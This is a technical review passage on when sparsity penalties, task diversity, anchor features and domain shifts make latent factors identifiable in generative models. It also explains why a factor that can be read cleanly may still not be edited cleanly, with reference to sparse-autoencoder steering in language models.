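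*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) studies sequences in which known actions influence latent factors, and identifies exactly which kinds of mixing preserve a given pattern of zeros. The same algebra applies to tasks. The hat cannot depend on the coat's learned coordinate, because the hat task uses the hat but not the coat. The coat can depend on the hat's learned coordinate, because no task uses the coat and so this mixing disturbs no zeros. Sparsity therefore supports Theorem 2 but not the extra step.

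### What the assumptions exclude

The proof needs two conditions. The first, the span condition, requires the data to include as many observations with linearly independent task rows as the task has relevant factors. The two cats above meet it, because their rows are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Zheng and colleagues argue that the condition is mild, because a handful of random samples will usually satisfy it when tasks are smooth and factors vary continuously.

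No number of samples is enough for a common kind of task, one that depends on the factors only through a weighted sum of two or more of them. If the task value were a + b, the row would be (1, 1, 0) for every cat, and the code (a+b, a−b, c) would need only one coordinate to compute it, so the inequality in Proposition 2 would be false. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, used earlier versions of both conditions to recover independent sources from their mixtures, and noted that a linear mixture does not meet them directly because its Jacobian never changes. A nonlinear task can have the same problem. A standard logistic classifier passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, which changes the size of the row from one cat to the next but not its direction. The span condition therefore fails if the task is the score of a classifier that adds up two or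 more factors in this way.

The inclusion condition covers the case where p and q differ between cats, as they do when φ is curved. The proof replaces these derivatives with a fixed matrix M that has zeros in the same places, and assumes that multiplying a task row by M never gives a nonzero entry where the learned task has a zero. This rules out a learned coordinate dropping out of the task merely because several of its effects cancel. Zheng and colleagues describe the condition as "almost always satisfied in practice".

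The code (ab, b, c) violates it. The hat's height is the first coordinate divided by the second, so raising the second coordinate alone makes the hat wider and just enough shorter to keep its area constant. These two effects cancel for every cat, but their sizes vary from cat to cat, so no fixed matrix with the same zeros can reproduce the cancellation.

This cancellation can't be ignored as a coincidence, because a sparsity penalty rewards it. The code (ab, b, c) computes the task from one coordinate, whereas the true code needs two, so its L0 penalty is lower. The same construction works for any task whose value can serve as a coordinate of an invertible code. A condition on the distribution of the code might have excluded the construction, but Theorem 2 has none. For tasks with several relevant factors, the inclusion condition therefore substantially restricts which learned models the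 theorem covers, and a perfect optimiser may well arrive at a model it doesn't cover.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) deals with an easier form of the problem. Its method starts from a code that is already correct up to a linear map and rotates it so that each coordinate affects few observed variables. A linear map cannot turn height and width into area, and the only cancellations that matter have constant coefficients, whereas a curved φ allows many other kinds. *DSReg* proves that, within suitable smooth families of models, cancellations with constant coefficients are absent for almost all parameter values.

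The optimistic view is still partly right when the inclusion condition fails. If a task depends on a single learned coordinate, and different values of the coordinate always give different task values, then the coordinate is the task's value on another scale. In (ab, b, c), the first coordinate is missing some information about the hat's shape, but it contains nothing about the coat. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to read the hat's area, but not for one who wants the full set of factors behind the task.

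### Why a block is easier to recover than every factor

Theorem 2 recovers the relevant factors only as a block. Separating height from width would require information beyond the task, because the task uses both. Replacing them with their sum and difference leaves the zeros of the task row in the same places.

Methods that recover every factor therefore need stronger conditions. Zheng, Ng and Zhang assume that the factors are independent. They also assume "structural sparsity", meaning that for each factor, some set of observed variables has only that factor in common. For the height of the hat, some group of measurements would all have to depend on height and share no other factor, such as width or coat. *DSReg* needs only that no two factors affect exactly the same observed variables, but its guarantee applies to codes that training has already recovered up to a linear map. When Zheng,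 Klindt and colleagues tested pairs of factors that did affect the same variables, their method could not separate the two factors in a pair, but it recovered the pair as a whole almost perfectly.

Other researchers had already proved results about blocks. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), which also recovers groups of coordinates instead of single ones, lists earlier work that separates blocks using paired observations, such as two views of the same scene. Theorem 2 doesn't require pairs, but it does require the task values, because the chain rule connects û to u only if both models assign the same task value to every observation. The theorem assumes these values are observed, and Zheng and colleagues suggest inferring them when they aren't.

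A block is also less useful than a set of separate factors. For "reading a book", the relevant block might include the dog's posture, the direction of its gaze and the position of the book, and a single coordinate inside the block may not represent any of these. If a task depends on every factor, the block is the whole code and the guarantee separates nothing. Several tasks that depend on different factors can divide a block further, depending on how the tasks overlap.

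### The test on synthetic data

Zheng and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data generated by a neural network with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant and pass positive ones unchanged. For each data set, they randomly chose one fifth of the latent dimensions as task-relevant. They trained a VAE with an L1 penalty on the connections between the latent coordinates and the task. They then computed R² between the estimated task-relevant coordinates and the true factors, separately for relevant and irrelevant factors.

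The relevant factors had a high R² and the irrelevant ones a low R². R² suits the claim because linear mixing inside the block, which Theorem 2 allows, doesn't affect it. The low R² for irrelevant factors supports the harder half of the conclusion, that the learned coordinates contain only the relevant factors.

Chance would not produce such a gap. If the factors were independent with equal spread and the learned code were a random rotation of them, one fifth of its coordinates would explain, on average, one fifth of the variance of every factor. R² would then be about 0.2 for both relevant and irrelevant factors. A model that used all its coordinates for the task would have a high R² for both. Something in the training must therefore favor the relevant factors, but it may not be only the L1 penalty, because training the model to predict the task also favors coordinates that carry task information.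 Zheng and colleagues describe no comparison run without the penalty, so the test cannot show how much of the gap the penalty adds.

The experiment also uses an L1 penalty, while the theorem is about the number of nonzero entries, and the two criteria can select different codes. On the synthetic benchmarks of Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, an exact count recovered the factors at least as well as L1, and using the count to refine the L1 solution closed the remaining gap. Those searches covered only rotations of a fixed code, so the two criteria might differ more in a VAE that can also bend and rescale its coordinates.

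### Cats and dogs with and without the penalty

The picture experiments are closer to what most users want from a generative model. Zheng and colleagues made a data set of realistic cat pictures with Flux, a text-to-image model, and defined three tasks: wearing eyeglasses, a hat and a tie. The edits use the L1-masked task operator described earlier, and the comparison version has no penalty.

In the pictures made with the penalty, the cats gain the glasses, hat or tie and otherwise stay much the same. Without it, other properties change along with the accessory, and Zheng and colleagues single out color as an example. The earlier hat-classifier example would lead us to expect this, since only the penalty favored the mask that left the coat unchanged.

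A second comparison uses a dog and four instructions: playing ball, jumping high, lying on the grass and reading a book. These are harder than adding an accessory, because a jump changes the outline of the whole animal. Zheng and colleagues judged that the model with the penalty changed only what each instruction asked for. Without it, the dog sometimes turned into a different dog or took on an unnatural shape, and an irrelevant background dominated some pictures. What should stay fixed is less obvious here, because "lying on the grass" mentions the background, so a new background is part of the task for that instruction but an error for "reading a book". Further pictures show latents that Zheng and colleagues identify with "running" and "season", which are hard to assign to any one part of an image.

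All of this evidence is visual. Nobody knows the true factors behind realistic pictures, so Zheng and colleagues rely on whether people can interpret the results. For the cats and the dogs, they don't report attribute scores, penalty weights or how many coordinates the mask kept. The examples show that colour changed without the penalty, but not how often it changed across the data set. The caption describes the selected latents as minimal but sufficient, though the pictures alone cannot establish that they are minimal.

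The penalty also shrinks the whole edit, so colour might change less only because everything changes less. Shrinkage is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the cats still gain their accessories. A fair test would adjust both versions until they added an equally clear hat, then measure the change in coat colour. Even without that test, the pictures are reasonable evidence that the penalty can help, because the comparison shows the kind of unwanted change it should prevent.

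They are much weaker evidence for Theorem 2. The theorem limits the readout, but the mask in the cat experiment limits the edit, and sparsity in one does not guarantee sparsity in the other. The two would be connected if the irrelevant factors did not depend on the task's coordinates, but the proof fails to establish this. Adding a hat could therefore change the coat even in a code that meets every condition of Theorem 2, and the mask may keep the coat fixed in a code to which the theorem does not apply.

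### Finite data and simple estimators

Identifiability concerns only perfect fits. Zheng and colleagues say that their lack of a finite-sample analysis is a limitation where data are scarce, though they note that developers often train the largest models on data from the whole web. Besides the noise in estimates, there is the problem that Theorem 2 depends on entries that are exactly zero, and an estimated Jacobian rarely has any. A researcher has to choose a cutoff below which an entry counts as zero, and a weak but real dependence can fall below it.

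*DSReg* has one example of the missing analysis. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues prove that every solution with the lowest count is close to the correct one if the cutoff and the error in the Jacobian are together small enough relative to how strongly the factors affect the observations and how visibly mixing disturbs the zeros. Exact recovery is impossible under noise because a slight rotation produces entries too small to cross the cutoff. This result again assumes that only a rotation remains to be found. Theorem 2 allows any smooth invertible map but has no such bound, so we can't tell from it how much data would be enough.

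Zheng and colleagues also call their use of the theory relatively simple, since it adds a sparsity term to a standard model. They see this as an advantage because developers can add such a term to almost any model, but they suggest that architectures designed around identifiability might do better.

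## A second view: sparsity separates factors only when tasks or domains vary enough

Theorem 2 guarantees recovery of a task's relevant factors only as a group. On a second view, a penalty can do no more than this with one task, and separating the factors from each other depends on how varied the tasks are. A penalty can favor one code over another only if the two need different numbers of coordinates. Tasks that depend on different, overlapping sets of factors create such a difference, while tasks that all depend on the same factors rarely do. Several theorems state how much variety is enough, and it can come from tasks, groups of data or the measurements themselves.

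### An example with overlapping tasks

Suppose cats vary in hat (h), coat darkness (c) and body size (b). One task is to predict how hot a cat gets in the sun, which depends on its hat and coat. Another is to predict how easy the cat is to see at dusk, which depends on its coat and size. Each of these values is a weighted sum of its two factors, and the weights change from day to day. The table shows how many coordinates a linear predictor needs for these tasks and for a third task, predicting the cat's total height, which depends on its hat and size.

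| Code | Heat (h, c) | Visibility (c, b) | Height (h, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h, c, b) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (h+c, h−c, b) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (h+c, c, b+c) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The heat task alone cannot distinguish the codes, since it needs two coordinates in all of them. Adding the visibility task rules out the rotated code (h+c, h−c, b), where that task would need all three coordinates, the first two to read the coat and the third to read the size. The heat task depends on the block containing hat and coat, and the visibility task depends on the block containing coat and size. Only the coat is in both blocks, so it must have its own coordinate.

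These two tasks do not isolate the hat, however. In the code (h+c, c, b+c), the first coordinate mixes hat and coat, but the heat predictor already uses the coat's coordinate, so it can correct for the mixing without using another. The height task doesn't depend on the coat, so a predictor that starts from h+c and b+c needs a third coordinate to subtract the coat. With all three tasks, only the clean code, up to order and scale, lets every predictor use just two coordinates.

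### The multi-task theorem

Lachapelle and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, all tasks share one encoder, which turns a picture x into a list of features f(x), and each task has its own linear predictor. The inner level of training takes a given encoder and fits, for each task, the best predictor that uses no more features than the true one. The outer level searches for the encoder whose sparse predictors fit best on average across tasks. Under the theorem's assumptions, any optimal encoder recovers each factor up to reordering and rescaling. The result also holds if training limits only the average number of features per task.

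The factors may be correlated, and the features need not contain everything about the picture. The assumptions are mostly about the tasks. Their weights must vary enough to determine the code up to linear mixing. The main condition for removing that mixing is task diversity, which means that for any two factors, some task must use the first without the second. Heat and visibility alone fail this condition because neither uses the hat without the coat, as height does.

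Different sets of factors are still not enough if each set comes with only one choice of weights. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample, which carries over to the cats if the three tasks are always to predict h+c, h+b and c+b. Let the true factors be the following mixtures of the learned coordinates s₁, s₂ and s₃:

h = 3s₁ − s₂ − s₃, c = −s₁ + s₂ + 3s₃, b = s₁ + 3s₂ + s₃.

Every factor depends on all three coordinates, but each task needs only two because h+c = 2s₁ + 2s₃, h+b = 4s₁ + 2s₂ and c+b = 4s₂ + 4s₃. Changing the weights reveals the mixing. For example, the task 2h+c equals 5s₁ − s₂ + s₃, which needs all three coordinates. The theorem therefore assumes infinitely many tasks, with weights that vary freely enough that such cancellations have probability zero.

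This condition also allows tasks that Theorem 2 excludes, namely fixed weighted sums of several factors. Such a task lacks variation on its own, so Lachapelle and colleagues get it from other tasks that weight the same factors differently.

Random tasks soon become diverse if each uses a fair share of the factors. Lachapelle and colleagues show that if T tasks each use every one of m factors independently with probability p, the probability that the set of tasks lacks diversity is at most

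m(m−1)(1 − p(1−p))ᵀ.

For six factors and p = 0.5, the bound is about 0.5% after 30 tasks. For 100 factors and p = 0.05, it falls below 1% only after 284 tasks. Very sparse tasks are each informative, but more of them are needed to cover all pairs of factors.

### Training with many tasks

The practical method replaces the exact limit on the number of features with a penalty on the size of the predictor's weights. For tasks with a single numerical label, this is the usual L1 penalty. Changing the encoder also changes the best predictor for each task, so the method uses implicit differentiation to calculate how that predictor changes and how this affects the loss.

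The scaling loophole exists here too, because an encoder can make its features larger to let the predictors use smaller weights. Lachapelle and colleagues prevent this with batch normalisation, which keeps each feature's mean and spread fixed. Without it, the features grew out of control during training and the predictors were less sparse.

The main test used 3D Shapes, a set of rendered pictures of an object in a room. The pictures vary in six factors: floor hue, wall hue, object hue, and the object's size, shape and orientation. For each task, each factor had a one-half chance of being included and, if included, received a random weight. The label was the weighted sum of the included factors plus noise. Each task had only 50 examples, but the model received new tasks throughout training.

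With uncorrelated factors and the best penalty weight, the MCC was 0.99, compared with 0.63 for a model with no penalty. With a correlation setting of 0.9, the MCC was 0.96, compared with 0.79 for a squared penalty. The true advantage in the correlated case may be larger than this gap, because correlation between factors raises the MCC of mixed codes. Disentanglement and completeness scores showed the same pattern. Lachapelle and colleagues also applied independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent coordinates, to the code trained with a squared penalty. This worked much less well when the factors were strongly correlated.

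Nearly all of these models, with or without L1, predicted the true factors well from the whole code. The L1 penalty therefore added little information about the factors and mainly changed how that information was spread across the coordinates. The penalty weight is hard to choose because prediction on new data doesn't show which codes mix the factors. Lachapelle and colleagues did not try to solve this problem, and their best scores relied on knowing the true factors.

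They also tested less diverse sets of tasks. When every task used all six factors, the L1 model did poorly, worse even than the model with the squared penalty. When each task used one of three fixed pairs, the MCC stayed reasonably high. This may not mean that the model separated the factors within each pair, because a code that separates the pairs but mixes the two factors in each pair equally already scores 0.71 if the factors are uncorrelated.

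In another experiment, every task used every factor, but the weights came from a Laplace distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. The L1 model separated the factors about as well as before, even though no weights were exactly zero. It seems to be enough that different factors dominate different tasks, although the theorem does not cover this case.

A separated code also helps sparse predictors learn from fewer examples. In a simulation with 100 features, of which five mattered, an L1-penalised predictor trained on the true factors reached an R² above 0.5 with 25 examples. With the same number of examples, the predictor had an R² near zero on a randomly rotated code. It needed about 150 examples on the rotated code to match its performance with 50 on the true factors. With enough data, the difference disappeared.

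On *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs for learning new categories from a few examples, Lachapelle and colleagues found that predictors could leave out about 30% of roughly 16,000 features with no loss of accuracy. This shows that sparse predictors can work well on photographs, but not whether the features separate the true factors, because those factors are unknown.

### Anchor features

Collecting many labelled tasks is expensive, but the measurements in a data set can replace them if each measurement, like a task, depends on only some of the factors. For example, each film's rating may depend on a few of a viewer's tastes, with different films depending on different tastes.

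Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) build a VAE on this idea in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*. The model gives each measurement j its own mask wⱼ over the latent code z and generates the measurement from wⱼ ⊙ z. The prior on the mask entries combines a narrow distribution around zero, which suppresses small entries, with a wide one, which leaves large entries mostly alone, so they shrink less than under an ordinary L1 penalty.

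The identifiability proof relies on anchor features, measurements that depend on only one factor. Every factor needs at least two anchors that respond to it in the same way. For example, the anchors for a taste for science fiction might be two films whose ratings depend only on that taste. The anchors don't have to be known in advance. Under the theorem's further assumptions, two anchors for the same factor vary together more strongly than either does with any other kind of measurement, so they can be identified from their covariances. Each anchor then gives a noisy measurement of one factor, and the model recovers every factor up to an invertible change of scale.

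The factors may be correlated, but each must vary more on its own than together with any other. Moran and colleagues give the example of news articles. If every article about sport also discussed politics and vice versa, a word specific to sport would be as closely associated with political words as with other sports words, and the covariances could not separate the two topics.

In simulations with two factors and seven measurements, the sparse VAE had higher disentanglement scores than a standard VAE at every level of correlation between the factors. Its scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.4 and then declined. In an illustrative run with a correlation of 0.6, the model started with five latent coordinates and correctly removed three.

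The real data sets allow only indirect tests. On film ratings, the sparse VAE predicted held-out data better than the standard VAE, with an average negative log-likelihood of 170.9 against 175.9 (lower is better). Some of its factors were also easy to interpret. One grouped *Alien* and *Gattaca*, and another grouped *Toy Story* and *Monsters, Inc.* But a model can predict better without finding the true factors, and interpretable groups are weak evidence that it found them, since a simpler method with worse predictions also produced interpretable groups.

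Moran and colleagues warn that their model does not suit images, because the same pixel may show a hat in one picture and a wall in the next. Anchor features are therefore more plausible for genes, words or ratings than for pixels.

*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) extends the approach to several studies that measure the same things in different groups, such as patients with different diseases. Some factors affect all groups and others only one. The two kinds are hard to separate because a model can store a copy of each shared factor in every study's private part and fit the data equally well. The paper's theorem avoids this by defining a factor as shared if the same set of measurements depends on it in every study.

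They also change the anchor condition. Two anchors may now respond to their factor with different strengths, but the response must always rise or always fall with the factor. This brings the theorem closer to the 2022 simulations, whose first two measurements, z₁ and 2z₁, count as a matching pair only under the looser rule. The new theorem recovers the number of factors and which measurements depend on each, as well as the factors themselves.

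In 30 simulated data sets, each with three studies, eight shared factors and two factors specific to each study, the method recovered most of the true structure. Moran and Krishnan also ran a harder simulation that imitated gene-activity data with 5,000 genes. They compared their model with multiGroupVI, which divides the latent code into shared and group-specific parts but does not try to separate the factors within each part. Their model had a much higher disentanglement score, but the two were about equally good at telling shared genes from group-specific ones. The sparse masks therefore seem to have helped separate individual factors but made little difference to separating the shared and group-specific parts.

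### Changes between domains

Variety can also come from domains, meaning groups of data in which the factors have different distributions. In the cat example, when hat and coat have equal spread, requiring independent coordinates does not rule out the rotated code (h+c, h−c). If a second domain contains pictures in which the hat has a variance of 4 and the coat a variance of 1, the covariance of h+c and h−c there is the difference between these variances, 3, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Only the clean code has independent coordinates in both domains.

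When the picture can be any smooth invertible function of the factors, the usual theorems need 2n+1 domains to separate n factors. In *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a similar requirement for measurements with noise of almost any form. With three groups of measurements that are independent given the factors, they recover the whole latent code up to an invertible map, but the factors can remain mixed. Separating them requires either 2n+1 suitably different domains or structural sparsity, the condition Zheng, Ng and Zhang used for independent sources.

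Li and colleagues prove that partial sparsity combined with limited variation across domains can be enough. If k factors affect one set of measurements but not another, 2k+1 domains suffice to separate them, because the missing influences rule out some mixtures. The general rule requires 2n+1 domains for n factors, so ten factors need 21, but five domains are enough if sparsity reduces every such group to two factors. With fewer domains, the theorem recovers only the group, not the individual factors within it. If every factor affects every measurement, the requirement is again 2n+1. The factors must also be independent within each domain.

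The two models that put this into practice, CG-VAE and CG-GAN, combine a network that adapts the latent code to the domain with an L1 penalty on the generator's Jacobian. CG-GAN adds this penalty to the i-StyleGAN mask. On synthetic data, Li and colleagues compared CG-VAE with a version trained without the penalty. When there were enough domains, both had an MCC of around 0.95. With fewer domains, the version without the penalty got worse while the full model stayed stable. With one domain, both did poorly, although the penalty still helped slightly.

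This is the most direct evidence for the second view, because the experiment varies both the penalty and the number of domains. The penalty helped most with an intermediate number of domains, when they varied somewhat but not enough to separate the factors without it.

The exact scores on one of the synthetic data sets are less clear-cut:

| Domains | CG-VAE, MCC | CG-VAE, D | CG-VAE, C | iMSDA, MCC |
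|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.586 | 0.608 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 0.952 | 0.589 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.936 |
| 8 | 0.971 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.959 |

iMSDA is an earlier method that uses domains without this penalty. Judged by MCC, CG-VAE hardly needed more than two domains. Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) were much lower and improved as domains were added, so each coordinate evidently still carried some information about other factors. The scores are averages over only three runs, and D and C varied considerably between runs. The theorem also cannot explain the high MCC with two domains, since it needs at least three to guarantee even one separate factor.

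Their experiments with pictures also used two domains, so the same gap applies. The red and green digits are still informative, because we know that a red 7 should become a green 7 of the same shape. Li and colleagues calculated a version of FID on pairs of pictures (lower is better). It was 107.39 for i-StyleGAN, which has the mask but no Jacobian penalty, 81.53 for CG-GAN without the mask restriction, and 67.04 for the full model. CG-GAN without the mask restriction made worse individual pictures than i-StyleGAN but better pairs, so picture quality can't explain its advantage. The Jacobian penalty probably helps keep the shape fixed when the colour changes, and the mask helps further.

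### Sparse links between words and pictures

Text-to-image models have a similar problem when a user edits the prompt. *Create and edit images like a smart artist* (2025), a news article from the university MBZUAI, gives the example of adding a crown to a picture of a dog. The model may also change the pose or background, or even produce a different dog.

In *Learning Vision and Language Concepts for Controllable Image Generation*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) study how to identify the latent factors in text and images together. In their model, text and images each have their own elementary concepts, and a graph shows which text concepts influence which visual ones. They prove that individual concepts in both can be recovered, up to the usual ambiguities, under conditions that allow discrete data such as words and do not fix the form of the distributions.

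Their image generator learns these concepts with sparse connections between them. If "crown" connects only to the visual concept for headwear, changing that word doesn't directly affect the background. Xie, Kong and colleagues report that the model outperforms existing text-to-image methods and gives users better control over individual concepts. This is encouraging for editing, where users often have to generate a new picture that may not resemble the old one. But the model's advantage over other complete systems may also come from other design differences, so it is weaker evidence about sparsity than Li and colleagues' comparison with and without the penalty.

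### Different footprints are enough after a linear fit

*DSReg* needs no labels, domains or decoder. It starts from LeJEPA, which trains an encoder to give successive observations similar codes while keeping the overall distribution of codes Gaussian. If the true factors are independent Gaussians that change over time in a simple, steady way, the best such encoder recovers them up to a rotation. No further test of the codes' distribution can remove that rotation.

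Zheng, Klindt and colleagues resolve the rotational ambiguity by looking at how the observations depend on the code. At a sample of points, they fit a local linear regression of the observations on nearby codes, which estimates the Jacobian without training a decoder. They then choose the rotation that minimizes the average L1 norm of these estimates. The encoder stays unchanged, so the method also works on an already trained model.

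*DSReg* requires that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, which is a weaker condition than the structural ones in earlier work. For example, lighting affects every pixel in an image, so the hat has no anchor feature, meaning no pixel that depends on the hat alone. The two factors still meet the condition because the hat affects fewer pixels than the lighting does.

Task diversity requires more than *DSReg* does, because for any two factors, some task must use the first without the second. *DSReg* can do with less because it assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and requires the learned coordinates to be uncorrelated too. In the cat example, the heat and visibility tasks alone do not rule out the code (h+c, c, b+c). But h+c and c both contain the coat, so they are correlated and the code is not allowed. The two tasks are then enough. Lachapelle and colleagues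 allow correlated factors, so they cannot exclude the code this way and need the height task as well.

In simulations where the factors' sets of observed variables were distinct but nested, *DSReg* recovered individual factors almost perfectly, while the unrotated codes remained mixed. Methods that used only the codes, such as ICA, failed, as expected from the symmetry of the Gaussian. With encoders trained on rendered pictures, *DSReg* matched a rotation fitted with the true factors. On dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, LeJEPA only partly achieved the required linear fit, which limited how well any rotation could separate the factors.

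Zheng, Klindt and colleagues also tested whether the separated codes were more useful. They gave simple modules access to only a few coordinates and measured control, short-term prediction, detection of unexpected events, and picture editing in three environments. *DSReg* improved all six results. These tests started from the true factors under a random rotation, so they show the value of removing the rotation when the factors have otherwise been recovered. All the benchmarks were simulated or rendered.

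### What divides the two views

The objection to the first view is that adding a penalty does not supply missing information. L1 did worse than a squared penalty when every task used all six factors of 3D Shapes, and CG-VAE did poorly on a single domain with or without its penalty. The tasks in the cat experiment with glasses, hats and ties differ, but presumably none of them depends on the coat. They can help separate the accessories from each other, but they don't stop the model from mixing the hat into the coat's coordinate. Task diversity would require a task that depends on the coat but not the hat, such as predicting coat colour. Labelling a factor the user wants to leave unchanged may therefore be as useful as labelling one the user wants to change.

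Supporters of the first view can reply that they seek only the block of factors that a task needs, so mixing within the block is not a problem. They can find the block with a single task, whereas the multi-task theorem assumes an unlimited supply of tasks. Their span condition also requires variety between observations, but this may be easier to obtain than hundreds of labelled tasks.

*DSReg* gives the reply some support, because it could still recover a pair of inseparable factors as a whole. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that their method would also leave some groups of factors mixed if the tasks were not diverse enough. Too little variety often produces larger blocks of mixed factors, but the codes can still be useful. Whether a block is small enough depends on the use. Putting a hat on a cat doesn't require separating the hat's height from its width, but making the hat wider at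 the same height requires a task, domain or measurement that depends on only one of them.

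## A third view: a factor can be read cleanly and still not be changed cleanly

Putting a hat on a cat means changing the latent code, but the theorems behind the first two views are mostly about reading it. They count the coordinates a model needs to compute a task's value. On a third view, this count is a poor guide to what happens when a user changes those coordinates. In the code (h, c+h), the hat can be read perfectly from its own coordinate but can't be changed cleanly through it. Experiments on language models suggest that this problem is common.

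### Rows for reading, columns for changing

Call the coordinates of this code z₁ and z₂. The generator recovers the hat as h = z₁ and the coat as c = z₂ − z₁. The weights in these formulas form a small table:

| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Hat, h | 1 | 0 |
| Coat, c | −1 | 1 |

Reading a factor uses a row, and the hat's row has only one nonzero entry, so its readout is as sparse as possible. Changing a coordinate uses a column, and the column for z₁ has two nonzero entries. A penalty on the hat's readout acts only on the top row, so it doesn't affect the −1 below. If the second coordinate were c + kh, raising z₁ by 1 would change the coat by −k, so the side effect can be any size while the hat's readout stays perfect.

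The edit that adds only a hat raises both coordinates by 1, so its L1 norm is 2. Raising z₁ alone has an L1 norm of 1. If the generator is frozen and the task loss measures only the hat, an L1 penalty on the edit therefore favors raising z₁ alone, which also changes the coat. An L0 penalty does the same.

Suppose the task loss also measures the coat, as (1 − Δh)² + (Δc)², where Δh and Δc are the changes in hat and coat. Without a penalty, the best edit is (1, 1), which leaves the coat unchanged. With an L1 penalty of weight 0.1, the best edit is (0.9, 0.85), which makes the coat 0.05 paler. In this code, the penalty causes the unwanted change, but it is small because the loss measures the coat directly.

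Training the generator together with the mask does not necessarily help. In both (h, c) and (h, c+h), raising the first coordinate by 1 adds one unit of hat and has an L1 norm of 1, so neither the penalty nor a hat classifier can distinguish the two codes. A discriminator that compares edited cats with real cats in hats could distinguish them, because the edited cats would be too pale on average. But it would miss an edit that made equal numbers of pale coats dark and dark coats pale. A VAE's prior would also discourage (h, c+h) if hat and coat are independent with equal spread, because z₁ and z₂ would then have a correlation of 0.71.

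The code (h+c, c) has the opposite problem, a clean edit but a readout from two coordinates.

| Code | Coordinates needed to read the hat | Effect of raising the first coordinate by 1 | Edit that adds only a hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h, c) | 1 | Hat +1 | (1, 0) |
| (h, c+h) | 1 | Hat +1, coat −1 | (1, 1) |
| (h+c, c) | 2 | Hat +1 | (1, 0) |

A limit on the number of coordinates used to read h would rule out (h+c, c), even though a user can add a hat there without affecting c by changing only the first coordinate. It would allow (h, c+h), where adding a hat without affecting c requires changing both coordinates.

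### What a clean readout does guarantee

The sheared code meets every condition of Theorem 2, the result by Zheng and colleagues on recovering a task's relevant factors. It produces the same pictures and hat values as the true code. The hat task has one relevant factor, so a single cat satisfies the span condition. The map from the code back to the factors has constant derivatives, so the inclusion condition also holds. Both codes use one coordinate for the task. The theorem's conclusion is correct too, since z₁ contains only the hat.

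The error is in the proof's extra step, which goes from the coat's independence of the hat to a zero derivative of the coat with respect to z₁. If hat and coat are independent, the coat is independent of z₁ across cats, but the derivative is still −1. Across cats, z₂ is on average one unit higher for each extra unit of hat, which cancels the paling from z₁. If an edit raises z₁ and holds z₂ fixed, nothing cancels the paling, so the coat gets paler.

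Shu and colleagues show, as a step in a proof, that if holding a group of coordinates fixed keeps its factors fixed, then changing the remaining coordinates affects only the remaining factors. The converse also holds. So if the hat can be read from z₁ alone, changing z₂ affects only the coat. A user can then recolour the cat without affecting the hat, but the result doesn't guarantee that adding a hat leaves the coat unchanged.

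Adding a second task that reads the coat solves the problem. The coat can be read from one coordinate in the true code but needs two in the sheared code. Together, the two tasks therefore need two entries in the true code and three in the sheared code, so the sparsity limit in Theorem 2 excludes the sheared code. Once the coat can be read from z₂ alone, raising z₁ cannot change it.

The task-diversity condition requires the second task to use the coat without the hat. Predicting how hot the cat gets in the sun would not help, because this depends on both factors and needs no more than two coordinates in either code. Even the coat task only stops changes to the hat coordinate from altering the coat, and other factors can still change. In the code (h, c, b+h), where b is body size, hat and coat each have their own coordinate, but raising the first coordinate while holding the others fixed still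 makes the cat smaller.

### Why ordinary data can hide a side effect

Most direct comparisons of reading and changing a factor come from research on language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a trained model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as a long vector whose entries, called features, are mostly inactive for any given input. Researchers usually look for a feature that is active when a concept appears in the text, then change its value to influence what the model writes (steering).

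*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares the change that a linear regression predicts for an edit with the edit's actual effect. In the sheared code, a regression of coat on z₁ has a slope of zero, so it predicts no change in the coat when an edit raises z₁ by one unit, but the true effect is −1. The entire gap comes from what Guo, Li and Chen call the omitted-variable term. Across ordinary cats, z₂ rises by one unit on average when z₁ does, but the edit raises z₁ alone.

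This pattern is also the edit that adds a hat and changes nothing else. A researcher could therefore find it by comparing the average codes of cats with and without hats, if wearing a hat is independent of the other factors.

The regression can also predict an effect that does not happen. In one example, two coordinates always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate alone does not change the output.

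They also prove a more general limit. If an edit moves the activations in a direction in which ordinary inputs never move them, two models can agree on every ordinary input and still respond differently to the edit. Without further assumptions about the model, no statistic computed from ordinary inputs and outputs can determine the edit's effect. A researcher with access to the model's internals can estimate the effect from gradients.

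The gap was large in their tests on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, which covered tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features chosen by a statistical importance test, the median effect of a small edit was only 3–5% of what the regression predicted. When they set individual features to zero and this had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the regression in 17–35%. In many of its failures, the regression predicted no change because it used only the last position in the text, while the feature was active elsewhere.

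These results concern whether an edit changes its target. Testing whether it also changes other things requires several labelled concepts, as in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues.

### Four concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that fills templates with randomly chosen words. Each sentence had labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past, neutral and news.

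They controlled how often positive sentiment and science occurred together by repeating some sentences more than others. They varied the correlation between the two concepts from 0 to 1 in the training data but kept it at 0 in the test data.

The language models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters, and both stayed frozen. Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on their activations:

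- ReLU SAEs have an L1 penalty on the features.
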